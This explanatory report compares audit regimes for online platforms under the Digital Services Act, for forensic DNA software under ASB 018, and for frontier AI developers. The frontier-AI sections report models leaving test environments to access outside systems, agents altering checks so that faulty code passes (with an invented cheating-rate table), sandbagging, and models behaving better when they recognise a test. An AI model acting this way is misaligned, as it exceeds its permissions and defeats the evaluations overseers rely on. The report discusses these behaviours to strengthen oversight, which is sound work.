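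| Auditor | Services | In compliance | Partly compliant | Not compliant | Withheld because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10, including Facebook and YouTube | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4, including LinkedIn and Booking.com | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3, including TikTok and Amazon | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
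| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deloitte could not reach a conclusion in 55 of 268 cases, about a fifth, for lack of evidence, while EY and KPMG reported this problem only where the Commission was investigating. Deloitte may have been stricter about evidence, or its clients may have kept worse records. Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando accounted for 48 of the 55 cases. No two firms audited the same service in that round, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from the auditors and how much from the platforms. A regulator could find out by having two firms audit the same service independently.

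The second round appeared in late 2025 and covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG audits platforms itself and has an interest in the system's reputation, but its first-round figures agree with Zornetta's. Both show 89% of verdicts as positive, with or without comments, and 11% as negative, if partial compliance in Zornetta's counts is classed as a negative opinion, as Google (2025) does in its report on Google Play.

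| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look far worse, because a platform can receive a negative one for failing a single duty out of dozens. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative overall opinions among the first 19 reports, while KPMG's chart shows 84%, or 16. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received none. Two further sites, the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

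Nearly every platform received a negative overall verdict, so that verdict is of little use for comparing them. The percentages for individual duties are more informative, but they leave out any conclusions that auditors withheld. The second round also included four newly audited services. The fall in negative conclusions may reflect better compliance, a different mix of platforms or more forgiving auditors, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

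In the first round, Wikipedia complied with all 77 duties that applied to it. In the second, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the act, and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times. KPMG doesn't explain the rest of the change.

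### Clear duties and vague ones

Auditors reached negative conclusions far more often on some specific duties than on the broadest ones. Under Article 16(5), a platform must promptly tell people who reported content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15%. Under Article 34(1), a platform must identify and assess the serious risks that its service creates for society. Only 5% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, but 45% were positive with comments, and in another 18% of cases the auditor was unable to reach a conclusion.

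Platforms may have done better in audits of their risk assessments than of their notifications because an auditor can point to a missing notification, but needs a view of what a good risk assessment contains before calling one inadequate. This is likelier than platforms really being so much better at judging their effects on society than at sending notifications. KPMG connects the many comments on risk to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of these duties.

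Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They asked whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the act requires an extra assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment. None of the three said a particular launch should have triggered one. To say so, they would have had to decide what "critical" means.

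The audits of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, were also limited. In its first report on YouTube, EY said it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. EY did inspect code and documents to check that YouTube had disclosed its main ranking criteria correctly. This is a useful test of transparency, but it doesn't show whether the ranking harms anyone. In the second round, no platform received a negative conclusion on the two articles about how recommender systems work and users' choice over them. That suggests platforms disclosed more and gave users more choice, but not that their recommendations became safer.

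The fixed template gave the first round of reports a generally consistent structure (KPMG, 2025). But Zornetta found that the reports covered different periods, and that few auditors systematically compared a platform's transparency report with the public database in which it must record its moderation decisions. Most auditors used the general assurance standard ISAE 3000, while those of X and Wikipedia didn't clearly explain what framework they had used. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of eight platforms, found that auditors differed significantly in how they documented even a fairly simple duty, letting influencers label paid content.

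Auditors still used different methods in the second round. To check whether platforms protect children, some examined outcomes directly, others examined the company's internal controls, and others did both. Different methods may be justified, since not every company has controls an auditor can rely on. At Zalando, for instance, the auditor never found the controls sufficient and had to test outcomes as well. But some auditors didn't consistently report which method they had used for which duty, so readers couldn't judge whether the choice made sense.

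### Withholding an opinion during an investigation

Auditors also used their freedom to leave duties out. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. Both were following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accountancy firms. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

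The argument is somewhat persuasive, because reasonable assurance is demanding and a regulator can obtain documents that an auditor never learns about. But Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation, and that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. An auditor who can't reach a verdict can still publish what they tested and found, which would give the public some information about the duties that most worry the regulator.

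FTI took a different approach with X by giving conclusions on duties that were under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on risk management. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and moderation affected risks to society. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce that assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a protection, but FTI expected it to consider whether the policy might also create risks.

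X declined to carry out these recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then replaced FTI with the accountancy firm BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative conclusion on any individual duty in the second report, but the report's overall opinion was still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of investigations.

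This is the closest thing so far to a documented case of a platform shopping for a more lenient auditor. The sequence of events supports Albert's suspicion, but it doesn't prove the motive, and the act allows a platform to change auditors. FTI's judgement can also be questioned, because it found that X gave researchers the access to public data that the act requires, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. The change of auditor explains little of the general improvement, because the negative share of verdicts fell by five percentage points and FTI's nine negative conclusions made up less than 1% of all first-round verdicts.

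### A standard for DNA software

ASB 018 is narrower than the Digital Services Act, covering one type of software and one kind of user. A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software compares this mixture with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute.

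The software relies on a laboratory analyst to estimate, among other things, how many people contributed to the mixture. If that estimate is wrong, the software models the mixture with the wrong number of people. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

A laboratory has to test such software in an "internal validation" before using it in real cases. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018 in 2020 to set requirements for these tests. One aim is to establish the software's operating range. In two recent federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

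Jin and colleagues compared ASB 018 with five validation reports totaling more than 280 pages. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and one each from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. The researchers listed every sentence of the standard that says what a laboratory "shall" do and read any unclear wording as generously as possible. On that reading, all five reports could comply. The researchers then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve at five of Ojewale and colleagues' audit stages, and found that the reports fell short at all five.

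### What the validation reports left out

The most serious gap is that some tests leave out the analyst's errors. When Palm Beach and Maryland measured how well STRmix distinguishes contributors from non-contributors, they gave it the true number of people in each mixture, which nobody knows in a real case. New York used its analysts' estimates for its 2021 report, and these were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Several of the software's failures to recognise a true contributor occurred in such samples. A test with the true number can therefore make the whole process look more reliable than it will be in casework.

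New York's report argued that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but the laboratory didn't test whether analysts do. The developer of STRmix also appears to have done some or all of the work for two of the reports. If so, any human decisions in those tests may have come from the company's experts instead of the laboratory's staff.

The laboratories rarely said in advance what result would be good enough. They wrote that ratios for true contributors should be "high" or that repeated runs should remain "close". Maryland found false positives in up to 1.3% of comparisons and false negatives in up to 16%, and concluded that the software performed "as expected". A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might each find one of those rates unacceptable, but the report didn't discuss what either would need.

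Sample sizes varied without explanation. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, and New York's 2021 report covered 40. If each mixture is an independent trial, even a perfect result would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 16% in Maryland and 7% in New York. Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether the software gives the same answer twice. In all five reports, the laboratories checked the accuracy of the calculation only on single-person samples, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard.

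The most consequential omission was that none of the laboratories used the failures they observed in testing to rule out any type of sample. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories decided to report ratios in a middle range, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This protects against weak results, but it doesn't help a defendant when the software wrongly produces a ratio of a million. A rule against using the software on the kinds of sample that cause such errors would help.

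Outsiders would struggle to check the work. The reports described the test samples as "varying" in their amounts of DNA and in how much the contributors' profiles overlapped, often without giving the range. One report charted the ratios for non-contributors without listing the values, although the chart showed several false positives.

### How the wording allowed it

Some of the standard's key terms have no clear definition. According to the standard, validation should reveal the software's "limitations", but only an accompanying factsheet explains that these are limits on which samples a laboratory can use the software on effectively. It mentions "predetermined specifications" in a definition, but never requires a laboratory to write any. It defines the system under test as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst.

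The standard also separates two requirements that belong together. Laboratories must cover accuracy and error rates under one, and evaluate the settings that users enter under the other. A laboratory can meet both by measuring error rates with perfect settings, then changing a setting in another experiment and noting whether the ratio goes up or down. These experiments would not show how often its analysts' mistakes lead to a wrong result.

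Verbs such as "address" and "consider" cause similar trouble, because it is hard to say what would count as failing to consider something. At least one requirement is impossible to violate. It forbids a laboratory from testing conditions that the earlier "developmental" validation didn't cover, but the standard defines developmental validation so broadly that the laboratory's own tests could count as part of it.

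The table gives some of the standard's wording, the least that Jin and colleagues think could satisfy it, and a stricter requirement. The stricter requirements are invented but follow the researchers' advice.

| ASB 018 | Enough to comply on a generous reading | A stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Note whether the ratio rises or falls | The laboratory's own analysts estimate the number for every test mixture, and the laboratory reports error rates based on those estimates |
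| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Discuss each one somewhere in the report | Before testing, the laboratory writes down the error rates it will accept |
| Perform "sufficient" studies | Test two samples that capture one source of variation | The laboratory justifies the number of samples of each type |
| Include samples that represent real cases | State that the software suits its intended purpose | The laboratory lists the types of sample it plans to analyse and tests each type |
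| Demonstrate "potential limitations" | Claim that the samples suited the intended use | The laboratory names the types of sample for which analysts may not use the software |

### How much can five reports show?

All five reports concern STRmix, and the laboratories used a reporting template from its developers, which may explain some of the similarities. Jin and colleagues expect around 100 such reports to exist in the United States, but the voluntary public repository held only five. Laboratories that publish may also be more careful than those that don't. The study therefore can't show how common these gaps are.

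Three of the reports date from before the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it, so the study is weak evidence about how laboratories behave when they try to follow ASB 018. It is better evidence about what the standard permits. If a report from 2016 can meet a standard from 2020, the standard may not have required that laboratory to change anything. A judge who hears that the laboratory complied may assume that it had to make changes.

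Even this depends on the generous reading. An accreditation body might interpret "sufficient" more strictly and reject some of the reports. Two of the paper's authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software, so they know its weaknesses well but aren't neutral. But their main findings are easy to check because the standard and the reports are public. Anyone can confirm that the standard never requires a laboratory to state the range of samples it plans to analyse.

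### Exact steps with different answers

Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do what, set the minimum activities, and require the intermediate steps that later steps depend on. For ASB 018, this would mean stating which tests the laboratory's own staff must carry out, replacing "address" with a specific measurement, and requiring the laboratory to define its intended range before it chooses samples. They also want people from outside the laboratories, including defence lawyers, to help write the standard, because laboratories understandably prefer flexible rules.

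Such a standard would still allow laboratories to differ. A county laboratory that handles only two- and three-person mixtures would state that range and test nothing larger. A city laboratory that analyses five-person mixtures would need many more samples, and might have to exclude samples with very little DNA. The two laboratories could also choose different error limits and give their reasons. Jin and colleagues explicitly don't ask all laboratories to use the same metric or threshold, or to test five-person mixtures.

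Under this remedy, a laboratory could still write down a lenient limit and then meet it. If Maryland had declared beforehand that it would accept false negatives in 20% of comparisons, its results would have passed. A written limit at least gives a defence lawyer something specific to challenge, and a judge can ask why the laboratory considered it acceptable. But where a wrong result can help convict someone, the standard should probably also set a maximum false positive rate for all laboratories.

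The same approach would suit the vague duties in the Digital Services Act. A rule could require every auditor to publish and justify their own interpretation of "timely", then test the platform against both that interpretation and the platform's own benchmark. A marketplace and a video site might have different deadlines. If EY had accepted Facebook's 72 hours under such a rule, it would have had to explain why.

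## Can one standard cover the most capable general-purpose AI systems?

A forensic laboratory can list the kinds of DNA sample it plans to analyse, and an auditor can test each kind, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't list every way its model will be used. Customers use the same model to draft contracts, check symptoms and write software, and a criminal may use it to look for weaknesses in a bank's network. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require the largest frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable of these models, to pay for a yearly audit. Six AI companies also told the White House they would hire auditors by the end of that year.

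### Why these systems strain an audit method

The auditor of a welfare-fraud model can start from its use, work out who might get hurt, and choose a metric and a threshold based on that harm. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including some its developer never thought of, so the auditor has to decide which harms to look for without a single use to start from. The developer also can't describe the model's operating range in any useful detail.

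These systems also change within weeks, often without a new model. A developer can rewrite the instructions the model receives with every request, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some questions to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" in their January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers. Suppose a developer makes three such changes a week, and each has an independent 1% chance of making an audit's conclusion wrong. After six months and 78 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or 54%. After a year it is 79%.

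Harm can also happen before customers are involved. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor who examined only the public products would have missed these problems, because they lay in how the companies ran their own tests.

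Security also depends on company practice. A developer may guard its public service well but keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public version's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

Auditors can't simply add up results for separate parts. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still carry it out when a program links many of its actions together. A model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. A favourable result for a company's best-known model may be correct but mislead people about the company's other models, such as an internal version with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this last mistake "portfolio blindness".

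### Auditing the whole company

One proposal is to audit the company as well as its models. The auditor examines the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and who uses it for what, and how the company makes safety decisions. The audit includes hardware because a company that can't account for its computing power may not know what its own staff are training, or may be hiding something.

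The audit covers four categories of risk. The table gives an example of each and shows how far Brundage and colleagues think existing rules cover it.

| Risk | Example | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal uses a model to carry out a cyberattack | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Partly | Fully |
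| Information security | A thief copies the model's weights | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Not covered | Partly |

To check the categories, the researchers went through the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The only incidents that didn't fit involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused little harm, such as invented citations in a book. This is reasonable evidence that the list covers familiar problems, but weaker evidence that it covers disasters that haven't happened yet or slow changes that nobody records as an incident. The researchers deliberately leave out some of these slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

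For each risk, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The auditor can choose the tests and adjust the scope, but registers the questions, metrics and criteria for success before seeing results. These rules are in tension, since an auditor who can change the scope can also avoid an awkward finding. A standard could allow changes but require the auditor to date and explain them, and still report the original tests.

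The weak point is the criteria, which Brundage and colleagues want fixed in advance, though they acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. Without one, two auditors could follow the same steps and still hold two developers to different expectations. Many of the paper's authors also work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC.

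### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would therefore list the model version, the safety settings and the ways people can use the system, along with the changes that would invalidate the certificate.

How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and incident handling, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts and raise an alert if the system moved outside its certified settings.

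Suspending a certificate after a material change only works if someone notices the change. An auditor who leaves after three weeks at a company has to rely on the developer to report it. The rule also needs a definition of a material change, and Brundage and colleagues say that there is no generally agreed one for AI. If every small update suspends the certificate, customers will start to ignore the suspensions. If only a new model does, the developer can connect the existing model to a dangerous tool and keep the certificate.

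### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much doubt remains after an audit. A hypothetical developer can illustrate how the levels differ. It sells a chatbot to the public, while its engineers use a more capable coding model that the company hasn't released. The company claims that none of its models can break into a well-defended network.

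An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance. The auditor tests the chatbot through its programming interface, in several versions and with safety filters on and off, and reads a small number of internal documents. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the chatbot can break into such a network. The finding doesn't cover the coding model, and the auditor relies largely on the company's statements about anything untested.

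AAL-2 gives moderate assurance, and the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, samples its training logs and computing records, interviews staff from several departments and checks that the tested chatbot is the one customers get. If the company ran a test ten times and reported only the best result, the auditor would have a good chance of finding out. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is honest, so a company could probably hide its coding model without being caught.

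At AAL-3, high assurance, the auditor can examine anything and stays for several years. The auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and accounts for the company's computing power, so a large secret training run should leave a gap in the accounting. The auditor would probably find the coding model. The company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. To reduce this danger, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor.

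AAL-4, very high assurance, assumes that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams inspect buildings without warning, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Even then, an auditor could miss a new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in established cryptography. Such a weakness seems more likely now than it did in January. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since made disclosures about cryptography, after which the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades.

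The table shows the researchers' estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Cost | Feasibility, as seen in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026, given better protection for trade secrets and more standard methods |
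| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues gives completed examples only for AAL-1. One is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that work at AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

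The levels are useful because they require auditors to state what the evidence can't show. But people could misread them, as they misread the assurance level on the Windows 2000 certificate. An AAL-3 audit can conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A standard should forbid companies from advertising the level without the audit's conclusion.

### What Illinois will require

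Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as modelled substantially on earlier laws in California and New York (*Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

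The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for any "large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by its abilities, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The Illinois thresholds are easier to check because they don't require agreement on a set of benchmarks. However, a company that builds a powerful model only for its own research may have too little revenue to need an audit.

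The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also review the framework every year, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid false statements about these matters. A different section requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The audit doesn't directly cover that duty, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

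A risk is catastrophic if, in a single incident, a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes the risk of a chatbot driving a thousand users to harm themselves in separate incidents.

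The auditor's report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the powers of the senior staff responsible;
- the people who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
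- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor used;
- the lead auditor's signature.

This list is better than those in many audit rules, especially on conflicts of interest. But it doesn't require the auditor to state a level of assurance or say when the conclusions lapse. The act also doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material". It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no such standard yet sets detailed criteria for frontier AI.

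A developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The act sets no date for the first report. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so a company may have followed its framework for only a few months when it is first audited, unless it already had one for another state.

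### Who writes the test?

The developer writes the framework, and so sets much of the test it has to meet. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, from assessing dangerous abilities to protecting model weights, but lets the developer decide what the framework says about them. The developer must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, but the act doesn't suggest any.

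Suppose one developer promises to delay a release if its model noticeably helps biology students plan the production of a dangerous virus, while another promises a delay only if its model can plan the whole process without help. An auditor might find that both kept their promises, even though the second released a model that the first would have held back. Facebook's auditor faced the same problem when it accepted the platform's own definition of "timely".

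The act may even reward vagueness. A company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a promise to "consider" outside advice. There are some safeguards. The framework is public, so critics can compare companies' thresholds. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Auditors also assess internal controls, which gives them some room to describe weak controls even if the company followed its framework fully. But none of these safeguards lets an auditor fail a company for setting its thresholds too leniently.

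Brundage and colleagues regard this as a general gap in the law. Existing rules mostly require companies to have a safety policy but seldom specify how strict it must be. One possible remedy they mention is for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies to work out how to stay below it. A more modest first step for an audit standard would be to have auditors give one opinion on whether the developer followed its framework and a separate opinion, with reasons, on whether the framework is adequate.

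The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum first fine. Either amount is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the fine alone gives it little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though bad publicity may worry it more.

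### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. According to Mascellino, the accord asks each company for four layers of control:

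1. Internal controls watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This arrangement resembles the one large companies already use for their accounts, and it covers internal development as well as released products. It started more than a year before the Illinois duty. But it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The government task force that oversees it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead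 his Super Intelligence Force*).

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

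The auditor's task is also unclear. In Mascellino's account of the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the auditor assesses whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". These are three different jobs, since a company's controls may work as planned but miss a danger nobody planned for, and a model may do what its designers intended and still help a criminal.

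The order of the deadlines adds to the difficulty, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the internal standards. An auditor may sign a contract before knowing what to audit against. News reports of the accord and the December meeting mention no test of the auditors' independence, list of models to examine, level of assurance or duty to publish the results. Companies could keep the promise by commissioning anything from a two-week check of a single model to a year-long investigation.

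Some of these gaps may close. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and that the government may let them set up a self-regulatory body. According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress is also considering three bills on frontier AI, two of which would rely on independent organisations to verify developers' work. For now, readers can learn little from a company's announcement that it has hired an auditor unless it also publishes the scope of the contract.

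### What common tests can compare

Using the same test for every model is appealing when methods differ this much. One such test could measure how often AI agents cheat on tasks. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a program might change the checks so that the faulty program passes. In the invented comparison below, a laboratory runs each of five models through the same 25 scenarios 40 times.

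| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| A | First company | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| B | Second company | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| C | Third company | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| D | Fourth company | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| E | Third company | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |

A customer who wants to hand work to an agent could hardly learn this from five audits that used five different methods. The third company's two models also illustrate portfolio blindness. Model E cheated almost eight times as often as model C, so an auditor who tested only model C would form a much better impression of the company than one who tested only model E.

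The test separates the best models from the worst far more reliably than it ranks the best ones. Each of the 25 scenarios accounts for 4% of the runs, so model B would get its score if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others. The gap between the two best models could therefore come from one scenario, and a different choice of scenarios might reverse their order. Model E, however, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

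A model with a low rate of cheating may still be unsafe in other ways. Its weights might be easy to steal, or it might help someone make a weapon. Once a score like this influences sales, developers also have a reason to train their models on similar scenarios. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies agree not to keep auditors' test questions or train on them. Auditors could also plant unusual marker text among the questions to detect later whether a model was trained on them.

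### When a model recognises a test

A low score is also misleading if the model behaves better when it detects a test. A model that cheats only when it detects no test looks more trustworthy than it is. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related problem, sandbagging, which makes a model look weaker than it is, and they expect it to become more likely as models grow more capable.

Suppose a model never cheats when it recognises a test, and cheats at its normal rate when it doesn't. Then

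measured rate = normal rate × (1 − share of tests recognised).

If model A recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate of 1% implies a normal rate of 10%, which is worse than model C's score. If it recognises none of them, or behaves the same whether or not it recognises them, its normal rate is about 1%. An auditor can't tell which is true from the score alone. The other models may recognise tests too, so their scores could also be too low.

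An auditor can show with 3,000 clean runs that a coding agent rarely deletes files, but only if the runs resemble real use. If the agent can tell tests from real use, the auditor has measured its behaviour in tests precisely but may have learned little about its behaviour at work. Running more trials won't solve this problem.

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its rules. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with records of real use, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which was designed to detect tests, an AI model may learn to recognise them during training without anyone intending it.

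Auditors can also make some scenarios more realistic than others and check whether the model behaves worse in the realistic ones. At AAL-2 and above, they can search the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. At AAL-1, they have less evidence to work with. A standard for frontier AI should require auditors to state in every report on a model's behaviour whether they looked for test awareness, how they looked, and what they found. If they didn't look, a low failure rate should be treated as evidence only of how the model behaves in tests.

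### Is it too early for a standard?

Some people would conclude that measurement is too immature to standardise, and Brundage and colleagues' review of current practice offers plenty of support for that view. Models may have seen benchmark questions during training, many benchmarks may not measure what they claim to, and the results of deliberate attacks depend on the tester's skill. An official standard could give these methods more authority than they deserve, which is why the UK government warned against certifying audit processes too early. The standard could also take years to revise, while models' abilities change within months. By then companies would have built departments around the old tests, and auditors would have little reason to look for new dangers.

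The opposite argument is that audits will happen even without a standard. Six companies have promised to hire auditors within weeks, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Without a standard, each company will negotiate its own terms, usually in confidence. The history of aviation also supports starting early. The United States introduced some certification in 1926, before the science of air safety was complete, with support from industry leaders who thought people wouldn't trust aeroplanes without it. It tightened the rules considerably after accidents such as the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. Drug regulation shows the harm of delay, since approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937.

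The comparison with aviation has limits. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, which an aeroplane doesn't do. Investigators also usually know when an aeroplane has crashed, whereas a poor measure of AI safety might go unchallenged for years because the harm is hard to see or hasn't happened yet. This is a strong reason not to use today's scores to decide whether a model is "safe".

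Immature measurements aren't a good reason to put off the rest of a standard. An auditor can record the model version, the number of attempts, the parts of the company left out, the source of payment and the failed tests without mature measurements. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluating frontier AI, consists largely of rules that would remain useful even if every current benchmark turned out to be worthless. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, the scope, conflicts of interest and any limits on access or publication.

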